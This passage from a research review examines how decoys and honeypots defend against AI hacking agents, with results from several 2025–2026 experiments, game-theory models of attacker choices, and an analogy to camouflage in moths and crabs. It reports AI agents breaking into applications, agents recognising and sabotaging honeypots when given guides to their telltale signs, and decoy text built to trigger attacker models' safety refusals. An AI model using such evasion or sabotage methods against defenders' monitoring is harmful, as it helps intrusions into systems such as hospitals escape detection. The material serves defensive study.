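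In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested stronger attackers. They ran eight publicly available attack agents with two different models each, and gave every pairing three attempts at a web application with a SQL injection flaw. They placed a fake page beside the flaw and made its replies adapt to what the agent did. Once the agent seemed committed, the page asked for an API key, the secret string a program uses to identify itself to an AI provider. They hoped the agent would hand over its own.

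The trap cut successful attacks from 46 of 48 runs (95.8 per cent) to 38 (79.2 per cent) and captured the agent's key in nine runs. But two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the less capable of the two DeepSeek models tested, accounted for five of the eight prevented attacks. Without those two pairings, successful attacks fell from 41 of 42 runs to 38. Claude Code succeeded in all six of its runs with or without the trap, and its models identified the request for a key as an attempt to steal it. The trap couldn't capture the key of another agent, Strix, because Strix's attack tools ran in a separate compartment that had no access to it.

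AgentSnare had a much larger effect. Its decoy is a fake computer, which the agent discovers through hints in the real application's web pages about a login for maintenance staff. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates one to suit what the agent has been looking for, such as a settings file that names an internal database and an account. An ordinary program then checks that the file is consistent with everything the agent has already seen and stores it. The agent finds the same contents if it reads the file again, and any file it deletes stays deleted.

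Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with publicly known flaws. The table shows how many applications each attacker broke into at least once in three attempts. Cowrie is a widely used honeypot with scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd is one that uses a language model.

| Attacker | No defence | 13 fixed lures | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
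|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed lures prevented nothing here, even though they included types that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues designed in 2025 to exploit language models' weaknesses. The effect therefore seems to depend on decoys that respond to the agent. With AgentSnare, agents spent half their actions inside the imaginary computer. They claimed 724 times to have completed the attack, and 648 of those claims were based on fake evidence.

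This experiment comes closer than any other to testing a defender that is weaker than its attacker. The model that invented the files has 4 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card, while the attackers included some of the leading models of early 2026. A more powerful defender did no better in a smaller test with a different attacker. That attacker broke into six of the 15 applications when they were undefended, none when the trained small model defended them, and one when the much stronger GPT-6 Luna did. It broke into four when GPT-6 Luna worked without the program that keeps the story consistent. With only 15 applications, these differences could partly be luck, but they suggest that a decoy's consistency matters more than the capability of the model that writes it.

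The defender still needed a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to produce its training examples by playing both sides in hundreds of simulated attacks. A hospital would have to get the finished system from somebody else. The real flaws also stayed open throughout. Each agent had only 200 actions, and about half of those went somewhere other than the decoy, so an attacker with more actions might still have found a way in.

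### Traps that slow, misdirect or switch off the agent

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested several other kinds of trap on a mock company account in Amazon's cloud. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 attacks by seven models. In each attack, the model had two hours to get at protected data, run its own code or gain extra privileges. The account already contained ordinary decoys that raise an alarm, but attackers still reached at least one goal in 70 of 71 runs.

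Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap designed to change the agent's behavior. One was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Four of the models had succeeded in a combined 39 of 40 runs. With only the fake report added, they succeeded in two of 40, because some agents treated the report as true and left exploitable targets untouched. With all nine traps in place, successes across all seven models fell to 13 of 70 runs.

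OpenAI's Astra accounted for eight of those 13 successes, in ten runs. The traps lengthened its average run from 9 minutes to 81, but mostly didn't stop it. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. Its results exclude runs in which the model refused to attack or the provider blocked it, so those runs don't count as successes for the traps.

An earlier experiment deliberately exploited those safety rules. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes decoy secrets containing text on a subject the attacker's model will refuse to handle. Dangerous biology worked on Western models, and politically sensitive subjects in Chinese on models from Chinese providers. Over 152 runs with five models, the share of attacks that gained full control of the account fell from 57 to 5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker in the test, it fell from 93 per cent to zero.

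The strongest model therefore did worst in this test, unlike in the later one, where the strongest did best. This is probably because the biology text triggers a refusal, either trained into the model by its developers or enforced by the provider, without needing to fool the model. An attacker might avoid the refusal by using a model without such safeguards. Tracebit had not yet tried the technique on models with their safeguards removed.

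### What decoys add after repair

Unlike these experiments, Ghifiardi compared decoys with simply fixing the flaw. The test used the mock records service and an even smaller attacking model, with 4 billion parameters. The attacker knew where to find both the debugging page and the records, and had 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

The attacker stole the records in all 20 sessions when the debugging page contained the real key, and in none when the page was removed. In the third condition, the page contained a fake key, and the service cut off anyone who used it. The attacker again stole nothing. In 19 of the 20 sessions it used the fake key and lost its access, and in the remaining session it read the page but then tried a key that the service didn't recognise.

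Ghifiardi concludes that repair prevents attacks and decoys detect them. This supports the sceptics, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, because removing the leaked key closed the attacker's only way in and left nothing for the decoy to prevent. The result shows that defenders should fix the flaws they know about, but the experiment couldn't test what decoys do about a flaw nobody at the hospital knows about, which is when the hospital needs them most.

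### From warning to response

Decoys have done well at detection in nearly every test. In a benchmark of ten models and 951 attacks, Tracebit (2026) found that decoys warned defenders before the attacker's first critical action in 95.9 per cent of runs, with a median lead of eight minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, but its figures are consistent with Ghifiardi's result of 19 sessions out of 20.

Using the warning is the harder problem. In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) calls eight minutes an uncomfortably short time to notice, understand and contain an attack. The hospital's two technicians would often need longer.

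A computer can respond much faster. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an intruder with a valid key logged in to a honeypot. The service refused the intruder's next request for records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single trial with a deliberately simple intruder, but the defender didn't need to be clever.

*Perry* suggests how much reacting to decoy contact matters, though it tested scripted attackers instead of AI agents. One test network copied that of the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers stole millions of Americans' records in 2017. Without decoys, one attack program achieved all its goals. It achieved 86 per cent of them against honeypots and fake passwords alone, and 3 per cent when the defence also monitored every machine closely for contact with a decoy and reacted to it. In a network modelled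 on a fuel pipeline company's, decoys alone made no difference to the same program, and the reacting defence cut its success only to 60 per cent. Each figure is an average of just three trials.

Whether a decoy stops an attacker or only reveals it depends largely on what happens after the alarm. A fake password can't stop an attacker by itself, but the system can shut out anyone who uses it.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

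The *Gingerbread House* experiment by Roh and colleagues takes this furthest. Its defence quietly moves attackers to an isolated copy of the application instead of shutting them out, so they can carry on without harming the original.

Before any attack, two AI agents prepare a plan. The first reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems most likely. The second designs the bait, such as fake pages, false passwords and hints that lead to them. In the basic version, no AI runs during the attack. A *router*, a fixed program that sits between visitors and the application, carries out the plan.

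The router treats every visitor as normal at first. It marks a visitor as a suspect for sending something that looks like an attack or requesting many pages that don't exist, but suspects still reach the real application. A visitor who opens a fake page, uses a fake password, or sends a recognisable attack to one of the places on the list is confirmed as an attacker. The router sends that request and every later one from the attacker to the copy, which has the same flaws as the original but holds a fake secret.

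Roh and colleagues tested the defence on all 40 of CVE-Bench's critical flaws, first against Claude Opus 4.8 and then against ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then built 20 new tasks that they had not used to design the defence. The extended version in the table adds stricter rules for confirming an attacker and an AI agent that plants more bait on the copy during the attack.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With the basic plan | With the extended version |
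|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from one run per task. Nine of the 40 ARTEX tasks with the basic plan have no valid run, mostly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool. Allowing for this, the true rate of compromise on such tasks could still be as high as 11 per cent. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 also overstates how well the defence works, because the designers had already watched that model attack the same 40 applications.

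The defence didn't stop ARTEX from hacking. With the basic plan, its attacks worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, and the real application stayed intact in all of those cases. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within half a minute, after five or six requests, and the copy then handled well over 90 per cent of its traffic. The danger is that requests sent before confirmation can reach the real application. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before opening a decoy that revealed it.

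How much the decoys contributed is less clear. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic plan, an attack on one of the listed places confirmed the attacker, and a system without bait could have detected that too. The bait mattered most when the list was wrong. The first agent named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. On six of the tasks where the agent missed it and ARTEX had succeeded without a defence, the router still caught ARTEX in time, either through bait or because ARTEX attacked another listed place first.

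Roh and colleagues didn't test having the router block confirmed attackers, which might have protected the real application just as well. But blocking would immediately show an attacker that it needs a new address, while an attacker on the copy may treat its attack as successful. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those 30, the same report called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs, although it had marked most of the traps in the questionnaire for attack.

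This experiment doesn't test a weaker defender. Claude Opus 4.8, which planned the defence, was also the first attacker's model and is stronger than the model behind ARTEX. The plan also depends on the application's code, and a hospital often can't read the code of software it has bought. But the planning happens once, before the attack, and a supplier could do it for all its customers. The hospital would then need only the router and the copy.

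### Attackers who change identity

The router protects the real application only while it can recognise the attacker from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiment because all the attacker's traffic came through an entrance that nobody else used. On the internet, the router would have to identify the attacker by an address or a login session, and it would treat an attacker that changed either as a normal visitor again.

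The copy could then help an attacker, because it has the same flaws as the original. The attacker could develop a working attack on the copy, then use it on the real application from a new address. If the flaw is in one of the listed places, the router will recognise the attack and divert it even from a new address. But for the 17 of 39 applications where the list missed the flaw, the first attack from a new address would probably reach the real application. Roh and colleagues did not test this, and they say their way of identifying clients is the assumption most likely to fail.

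Cutting off an intruder by identity has the same weakness. Ghifiardi's service imposed a 15-minute ban on anyone who used the fake key, and in one test with several attacking agents, it caught three within a minute of serving the bait. The other agents kept their access because Ghifiardi designed the ban to spare innocent users. A real team of agents could have one member test every suspicious key while the others waited for the result.

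### False alarms from honest agents

An automatic response also does more damage when the alarm is false. Roh and colleagues ran a harmless link-following program on each defended application, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. But the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. If the router mistook a real user for an attacker, that user would stay on the copy indefinitely. A doctor, for example, might spend an afternoon entering notes into fake patient records.

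Legitimate AI agents are more likely than people to cause such mistakes. The one that Ghifiardi's defence locked out had found the fake key on the debugging page, which it didn't need to visit. In another test, a legitimate agent with a larger model saw the same bait and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the questionnaire results suggest the problem could be common. A hospital's AI assistants may run on the same models that marked most of the bait for attack.

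If the hospital's assistants carry out 500 tasks a day and use a fake key in one task out of 500, the hospital would get about 365 false alarms a year, perhaps for a single real intrusion. Even at that low rate, decoys would no longer spare a small staff from chasing false alarms.

Traps that interfere with the attacker's model carry a similar risk. Tracebit acknowledges that text meant to make an intruder's AI refuse to continue could also stop a customer's own assistants. It suggests choosing text that affects only models the customer doesn't use, but that text wouldn't stop an intruder who uses the same model as the customer.

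Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute ban. Such a ban limits the harm to an honest assistant, but it also lets an intruder try again once it expires.

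## Do decoys still work on an attacker that expects them?

An intruder who comes back after a 15-minute ban knows that the hospital uses decoys. Few experiments have told AI agents even that much. Roh and colleagues, for instance, told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but didn't tell them whether there was a honeypot or how to detect one. Critics suspect that decoys do well in such tests only because the attackers are unprepared. Supporters reply that a good decoy is hard to recognise, and that an attacker who suspects everything will waste time or pass over real systems.

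### The Rouxii experiment

Cordeiro and colleagues used Rouxii to test attackers that expect decoys. In this program, a language model chooses how to probe a network's services and then decides whether each is real or a honeypot. They tested three freely available models of about 30 billion parameters on eleven arrangements of a small network. The decoys imitated remote logins, web pages and industrial equipment such as fuel tank gauges.

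The main comparison is between two groups of runs that differed only in their instructions. One group had to judge the services unaided, while the other received an explanation of the known signs of honeypots and a rule for turning those signs into a verdict. Including runs of two other attack programs, twelve rounds of testing produced 1,544 reports.

| Type of decoy | Recognised by unaided agents | Recognised by guided agents |
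|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 68% | 98% |
| Web page | 38% | 99.5% |
| Industrial equipment | 1% | 96% |
| All 1,008 decoys | 19% | 97% |

The guided agents also raised fewer false alarms. They mistook the real remote login service for a honeypot in one of 142 cases, while the unaided agents did so in seven of 142.

In both groups, the probes picked up at least one of the known signs in more than 99 per cent of cases. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the unaided agents had nearly the same evidence but failed to interpret it.

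But the guidance covered the same honeypots used in the test, so the result shows how well models apply published knowledge, not how well they would find the flaws in an unfamiliar decoy. The network also contained no real web pages or industrial equipment, so an agent that called every such service a honeypot would have been right every time. Only the remote logins tested whether agents could tell real from fake, and guidance raised recognition of those from 68 to 98 per cent. That is still a large improvement, and any attacker can read the same research.

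An attacker that recognises a decoy may also sabotage it. Cordeiro and colleagues gave the agents ways to sabotage honeypots, and the guided agents tried in 99 per cent of the cases where they had the option, with a reported success rate of 67 per cent. The researchers told the honeypots' developers about the flaws before publishing.

### One real system among 99 decoys

Suppose the hospital hides one real records server among 99 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart tries the 100 servers in random order until it reaches the real one, which takes (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 tries on average.

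An attacker that spots 19 per cent of the decoys can skip those. About 80 decoys remain, and the attacker tries half of them on average before reaching the real server, so it needs about 41 tries. An attacker that spots 97 per cent has about three decoys left and needs about 2.5 tries.

These figures are for a hypothetical attacker that spots decoys without using up a try, recognises the real server once it gets in, and never mistakes it for a decoy. This attacker also avoids the decoys it spots, although in practice models often attack traps they have recognised.

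Mistakes about the real server are easy to add. Let t be the share of decoys that the attacker flags and f the chance that it flags the real server. If it leaves flagged systems until last, the average number of tries is

1 + (99/2)(1 − t + f).

Only the difference between t and f matters. With Rouxii's rates of 97 and 0.7 per cent, the average number of tries rises slightly, to 2.8. PentestGPT, one of the other two programs in the experiment, flagged 11 per cent of the decoys and 13 per cent of the real services, so its flags would not have helped it.

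Decoys lose their power to slow an attacker well before they lose their power to reveal it.

| Share of decoys the attacker spots | Average tries to reach the real server | Chance of trying a decoy first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 99% |
| 19% | 41 | 99% |
| 97% | 2.5 | 68% |

Even the best attacker in the table would set off an alarm about two times in three. The real risk of detection may be higher, because an attacker usually has to probe a decoy to recognize it. Rouxii's agents had to probe a service before they could tell whether it was a honeypot, so a honeypot that raises an alarm at any contact would have caught both guided and unaided agents.

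### Attackers with a limited budget

An attacker can save money even if it recognizes decoys imperfectly. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, an agent attacked a pool of 12 real machines and eight decoys with a fixed budget for its language model. A check before each break-in rejected four of the decoys and none of the real machines. A second check, made after a break-in, cut the average amount wasted on a decoy from 50 cents to about 4 cents.

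With $5 to spend, the agent broke into 11 real machines over three runs. An agent that divided its budget equally between targets broke into nine, and one that picked targets at random broke into seven. With $1, the checks made no difference to how many real machines the agent broke into.

Three runs are too few to measure such an advantage precisely. The second check made no mistakes largely because it relied on a difference the researchers had built into the test network that separated every real machine from every decoy. A defender might not leave such a clear difference. With $5, the agent still entered more than half of the decoys that had passed the first check, and any of them could have raised an alarm.

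### Were the decoys too easy?

The honeypots in both experiments were mostly well-known open-source products, whose faults researchers have studied for years. A hospital could use better decoys, but many defenders don't. In the internet survey of honeypots that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, 27 per cent had gone without an update for 31 months.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested newer decoys against attackers that knew they might meet one. A language model imitated each of 16 web applications, using a formal description of the requests the application accepts. Four AI agents tried to achieve a set goal, such as deleting a database table, and had instructions to leave if they detected a honeypot. The agents recognised these decoys 24 per cent of the time on average, even though the decoys ran on fairly cheap models, one with just 9 billion parameters. Simple decoys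 with fixed replies did much worse, and one agent recognised Trapster, an existing open-source honeypot, at least 97 per cent of the time.

The 24 per cent is close to the 19 per cent that Rouxii's agents managed without guidance. In both cases the agents knew that a service might be fake, but had no list of that decoy's faults. Expecting decoys in general seems to help an attacker far less than knowing the specific product it faces.

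Kerckhoffs's principle suggests planning for an attacker that knows the product and has written its own guide to it. No published experiment appears to have given attackers a guide to decoys made for one application, so it is unclear how far recognition would rise from 24 per cent. A guide written for one hospital might not work at another, unless the model that generates the decoys makes the same mistakes everywhere.

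A defender can build decoys from real software so that less has to be faked. *Say Shibboleth* describes traps built on working services, where visitors have to give information before they receive something that looks valuable. Agents told to give a false name for their model did so, but their writing still helped to identify it. The traps therefore remained useful against attackers that hid their model's identity, although the experiment didn't measure how many would have recognised the traps.

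Roh and colleagues' isolated copy goes further by running the same application as the original. But in seven runs, an attacker that had broken in could see a label that distinguished the copy from the original. Roh and colleagues warn that an attacker that checks for deception could weaken their defence, but they did not test one.

### Does fear of decoys slow an attacker?

Attackers that worry about decoys might avoid real systems too. Cordeiro and colleagues asked Rouxii's agents for their next step, then asked again after telling them that the network contained honeypots. The warning led the guided agents to avoid 40 per cent of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 23 per cent for the unaided group. However, the agents were answering a questionnaire, and the targets included both real services and decoys. Avoiding more decoys would make the agents better attackers, so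 these percentages don't show how much the warning would protect real services.

Vero and colleagues measured the effect on real targets by running the same agents against applications with a known flaw, with and without the warning about honeypots.

| Agent | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini CLI | 91% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple agent | 55% | 69% |
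| Gemini 3 Flash in a simple agent | 60% | 59% |

The warning did not clearly harm any of them. In the Tularosa study, warning professional red-teamers about decoys that did not exist also had no statistically significant effect.

Gemini CLI was the most suspicious agent, and mistook real applications for honeypots 26 to 32 per cent of the time, depending on how much it knew about the applications. The test included both secure and vulnerable applications. Since the agent broke into about 86 per cent of the vulnerable ones, most of its false alarms were probably about applications it couldn't have broken into anyway. Agents seem to suspect a honeypot when an attack isn't working, so their suspicion does little to protect a system where the attack works.

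### Real systems disguised as decoys

A defender could try to cause more of these mistakes. In the formula for the 99 decoys, raising f helps the hospital exactly as much as lowering t by the same amount. If an attacker spots 97 per cent of the decoys but mistakes the real server for a decoy half the time, it needs about 27 tries instead of 2.5.

Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, proposed giving real computers some signs of a honeypot so that attackers would leave. They calculated when a rational attacker would give up. In their example, scouting a computer takes one minute, breaking in takes another 30, and a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to the attacker as a real computer. An attacker that thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer is a honeypot should leave if it expects the attack to take more than about 18 minutes longer. The signs therefore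 have to raise that much suspicion within about the first 12 minutes of the break-in.

This assumes that another computer would suit the attacker just as well. That may be true for someone collecting machines to send spam, but the intruder in Argentina had chosen a particular healthcare organisation and would have had less reason to move on.

The disguise also works best while it is rare. Rowe and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of all computers were disguised, checking for the disguise would be worthwhile for an attacker only if it took less than 26 seconds. They thought such a fast check was unlikely, but an AI agent that can write and run its own tests might manage it today. If half of all computers were disguised, attackers would have good reason to check even if it took longer.

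The field evidence is weak. Rowe and colleagues spent 46 weeks counting attacks on honeypots they had made little effort to conceal. The attacks declined, but the study did not compare them with attacks on machines that lacked signs of being honeypots, and attackers tend to lose interest in any new machine after a few weeks. The researchers call the results inconclusive. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* suggests an easier approach: installing a real system where attackers have already found a honeypot, so that the honeypot's reputation protects it.

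Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, analysed a game in which the defender can present any system, real or fake, as either kind. The attacker then attacks it or leaves it alone. An attacker that can't test the systems should ignore how they look, because the defender has no reason to be honest. It should go by the share of decoys in the network. Let d be that share, G the gain from attacking a real system and L the loss from attacking a decoy. Attacking pays if

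(1 − d)G > dL.

The attacker attacks everything until the share of decoys passes a threshold, then attacks nothing. In Pawlick and Zhu's example, that threshold lies between 40 and 41 per cent, so one extra decoy in a hundred can stop the attacks.

A 40 per cent threshold means that the loss L is 1.5 times the gain G. If the attacker can test each system and attacks only those that pass, the gain is multiplied by 1 − f, the chance that a real system passes, and the loss by 1 − t, the chance that a decoy passes. With the unaided Rouxii agents' rates, the threshold rises to only 44 per cent. With the guided agents' rates, it rises to about 96 per cent, so the hospital would need more than 20 decoys for every real system to deter the attacker.

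Better recognition doesn't always hurt the defender, though. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied decoys that have some probability of showing signs that they are fake, and found that the defender sometimes gains when the attacker has an accurate detector. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that the attacker always gains from being able to detect honeypots. Both sides can gain because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker that would otherwise have attacked everything may trust its detector and leave alone a real system that it flags by mistake. These results come from models with assumed payoffs, and a hospital would find it hard to tell whether a better detector would help or hurt it.

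### What a perfect decoy would require

A perfect decoy would respond to every possible test with the same probabilities as a real system. Every test would then flag decoys and real systems equally often, so t would equal f and the attacker would be back to 50.5 tries. Statisticians call the largest gap between t and f that any test can achieve the *total variation distance*, which is zero for a perfect decoy.

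Getting close to zero is hard because small differences add up. Suppose a probe gives a suspicious result on 55 per cent of tries against a decoy and 45 per cent against a real system. The attacker learns very little from one try, but if the results are independent, it can repeat the probe and go by the majority.

| Probes per system | Decoys flagged (t) | Real systems flagged (f) | Average tries among 99 decoys |
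|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 46 |
| 100 | 84% | 16% | 17 |
| 400 | 98% | 2% | 3 |

If the defender halves the difference between a decoy and the real system, the attacker needs about four times as many probes to tell them apart with the same accuracy. So each time attackers can send four times as many probes, the defender has to halve the remaining difference to keep up. The defender usually fixes the easiest faults first, so each halving is harder than the last. The defender's best hope is that so many probes will set off an alarm.

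If the hospital adds decoys instead of improving them, it needs many more as the attacker gets better at spotting them. To restore the original 50 tries, it would need about 3,300 decoys against an attacker that spots 97 per cent of them, and 9,900 against one that spots 99 per cent.

Some ways of saving money or making decoys more active also make them easier to recognise. When Vero and colleagues had a decoy reuse stored replies, one agent's recognition rate rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Telling the decoys to persuade attackers that the application was secure kept attackers busy for longer (an average of 102 requests, up from 79), but also raised the recognition rate from 24 to 45 per cent.

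A convincing decoy needs believable contents as well as believable replies. Rowe and colleagues showed 14 students and staff pairs of technical passages, one real and one that a program had garbled. The participants picked the real one 64 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Language models can now write much better fakes, but the hospital's decoy would also need years of plausible records and signs that staff used them every day.

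The surest way to get all this right is to copy a real server completely, but the copy would then contain the real patient records. This is the conflict between realism and safety that Bridges and Mitchell describe.

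## What do camouflage arms races show about predators that learn?

A moth resting on a tree trunk is in a similar position to the hospital. The bird hunting it sees well, remembers what it has caught and improves with practice, while the moth can do little except keep still. Many moths survive anyway. Biologists have studied how such weak defenders survive and how much of their protection lasts once predators learn what to look for.

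### Matching, breaking up and varying

An animal with *background matching* has the colours and patterns of its surroundings, like a bark-coloured moth on bark, but its outline may still give it away. *Disruptive coloration* breaks up that outline with contrasting markings, some of which cross the edge of the body. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020) describes both as ways to reduce the useful information that reaches the predator.

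Members of one species can also look different from each other. About 45 per cent of North American *Catocala* moth species come in more than one form, and some have as many as nine (Bond and Kamil, 2002, *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*).

Only this variation is a kind of unpredictability. The other two can protect a moth even if all moths look the same and the bird knows exactly what they look like, because the moth is still hard to see. Variation leaves the bird unsure what to look for. (Some prey also flee erratically, which makes their movements unpredictable rather than their looks.)

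Predators can get round camouflage by making prey move. Galloway and colleagues give the example of the painted redstart, a bird that spreads its wings and tail to startle insects into flight. They cite a study in which 81 per cent of camouflaged prey fled from such displays. This resembles a circumvention attack, since a moth in the air gains nothing from looking like bark or being different from other moths.

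### Why rare forms gain

Searching for several things at once is hard, so a bird tends to concentrate on the features of the prey it has been catching. This learned attention, called a *search image*, makes the bird better at finding that kind of prey and worse at noticing others.

Suppose a wood contains 90 brown moths and 10 grey ones, all equally hard to see. A bird at first catches mostly brown moths because there are more of them, so it forms a search image for brown. It then finds half of the brown moths but only a fifth of the grey. That leaves 45 brown moths and 8 grey, so the grey share has risen from 10 to 15 per cent. If the survivors have young that look like them, the grey share keeps rising until the bird meets grey moths often enough to form a search image for them too.

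Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because a moth's chance of survival depends on how common its form is. It can maintain several forms in one population for a long time. The result resembles a mixed strategy, although the moths don't choose their forms. Rare forms gain only because the bird's attention is limited. If the bird found both colours equally easily, the grey share would stay at 10 per cent.

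### Blue jays and digital moths

Bond and Kamil tested this with four captive blue jays and a population of digital moths. The jays looked at grainy grey screens, half of which contained a moth, and got a food pellet for pecking it. Each day a program bred 200 new moths from the previous day's. An overlooked moth was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average found moth, and random mutations added new patterns. Bond and Kamil ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

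For comparison, Bond and Kamil also bred moths without birds. In 200 runs, the program picked parents at random. In another 200, it favoured well-hidden moths about as strongly as the jays did, regardless of how common each pattern was.

The hunted moths became 95 per cent more varied and matched the background 29 per cent better. In all three runs they ended up more varied than moths bred only to be well hidden, which is the main evidence that the jays gave rare patterns an advantage. But they were less well hidden than those moths, because an unusual moth could survive with a poorer match to the background.

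Variation helped only moths that were already hard to see. The jays found 76 per cent of the best-hidden moths, and were more likely to miss one if it looked unlike the last moth they had found. They found about 90 per cent of the more visible moths, and looking different gave those no clear protection.

The jays' average accuracy hardly changed during each run of 100 generations, even as the moths became more varied and better hidden, and accuracy rose from one run to the next. A single very good disguise did better than variety in an earlier experiment with fixed patterns, where Bond and Kamil introduced a form so hard to find that it drove all the others extinct.

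### Switching between crab patterns

*Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* (Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a change of pattern hinders a searcher. People played a computer game in which they looked for one shore crab at a time in photographs of natural backgrounds. The game showed the same crab several times in a row, so that players could form a search image, and then switched to another. The results cover 1,751 games and 40,354 captured crabs.

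Players got faster at catching the same crab as they saw it repeatedly. When the game switched to a different crab of the same general type, the average capture time rose by 13 per cent, from 2.7 to 3.1 seconds. When it switched to another type, such as from a green crab to a pale one, the time rose by 28 per cent, from 2.6 to 3.4 seconds.

As with the jays, the effect depended on how well hidden the prey was. An unfamiliar crab whose colour matched the background well took 60 per cent longer to find than a familiar one that matched equally well. If the match was poor, the unfamiliar crab took no longer than the familiar one.

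Some crab types were also harder to switch to than others. Players had difficulty finding pale crabs and crabs with disruptive markings whichever type they had seen before, regardless of how much the two types differed. A defender therefore can't assume that the most dissimilar alternative will confuse a searcher most.

Troscianko and colleagues argue that a delay of less than a second could matter a great deal in nature, because a bird that doesn't spot a crab at first glance will often move on. An attacker that has chosen one particular hospital has less reason to move on.

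### Which camouflage do people learn fastest?

The camouflage that works best at first may not stay the best as predators learn. In *Defeating Crypsis*, Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013) asked 420 people to find triangular "moths" on photographs of bark. Some targets had low- or high-contrast patterns, with or without markings that crossed the edge. Others had a single white or green mark that might distract the searcher from the outline. The table shows which kinds people learned to find faster with practice.

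| What each person saw | People | Differences in learning |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of target only | 180 | None found |
| Four kinds together on each screen | 40 | People learned high-contrast patterns faster than low-contrast background matching |
| Five kinds, one target at a time | 80 | None found |
| Two kinds, one target at a time | 120 | People learned low-contrast background matching faster than targets with a white mark |

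High-contrast disruptive targets were the hardest to find overall in the first three experiments. But when people saw four kinds of target together, they improved fastest at finding the high-contrast disruptive ones. Troscianko and colleagues suggest that low-contrast targets that matched the background would eventually have become as hard to find, or even harder. These differences in learning appeared only in some set-ups, so how fast people learn to spot a disguise seems to depend on what else they are searching for.

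Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2018), in *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images*, studied switching in more detail. They showed each of 360 people two kinds of target in mixed order, then either more of the mixture or a run of one kind, and finally a run of one kind. No two targets were identical.

Most people still got faster, including those who kept seeing a mixture. They must have learned something the targets had in common, so making each one unique did not stop them learning. The exception was runs of disruptive targets, on which people did not improve and sometimes got slower. Only one comparison between people who had switched target types and people who had not was statistically significant. It involved a change from targets with a distracting mark to disruptive ones, and the result may be due to chance.

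### Wild birds and printed prey

Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) tested evolving prey outdoors in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*. They hid food under small plastic shells with printed patterns and placed four shells on each tray of gravel. The two shells that birds attacked last in each tray normally became the parents of the next generation. The predators were carrion crows in the first run and mainly a robin in the second. Over 11 to 16 generations, the birds encountered 1,296 evolved prey.

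The patterns got better at breaking up the shells' outlines, but most other gains were small and inconsistent. In one population, the average colour difference between shells and gravel fell from 10.3 to 9.3 units, but birds can usually see a difference of 1 to 3 units. In another, the colour match got slightly worse.

This experiment tested whether camouflage improves under hunting, so its weak results don't show that variation fails to protect prey. A follow-up with 12 human volunteers is more informative about learning. When the prey started with a wide range of colours, which often made them conspicuous, their camouflage improved no more consistently than if their parents had been chosen at random. Briolat and colleagues think the volunteers learned faster than the prey evolved. When the prey started with colours found in the gravel, they became steadily better hidden and harder to find.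 A defender that starts with poor disguises may therefore never catch up with an opponent that learns quickly.

### Eggs that are hard to forge

Variation can also help a defender recognise an impostor. The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in other species' nests, where its chicks usually outcompete the hosts' own. One of these hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, throws out eggs that look different from its own. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, explain that each prinia female always lays the same type of egg, but the type differs greatly between females. The colours range from white and blue to olive green and brick red, and the markings vary too. Cuckoo finches lay a similar range of eggs, but they don't choose nests where their own egg will match, so their success depends on luck.

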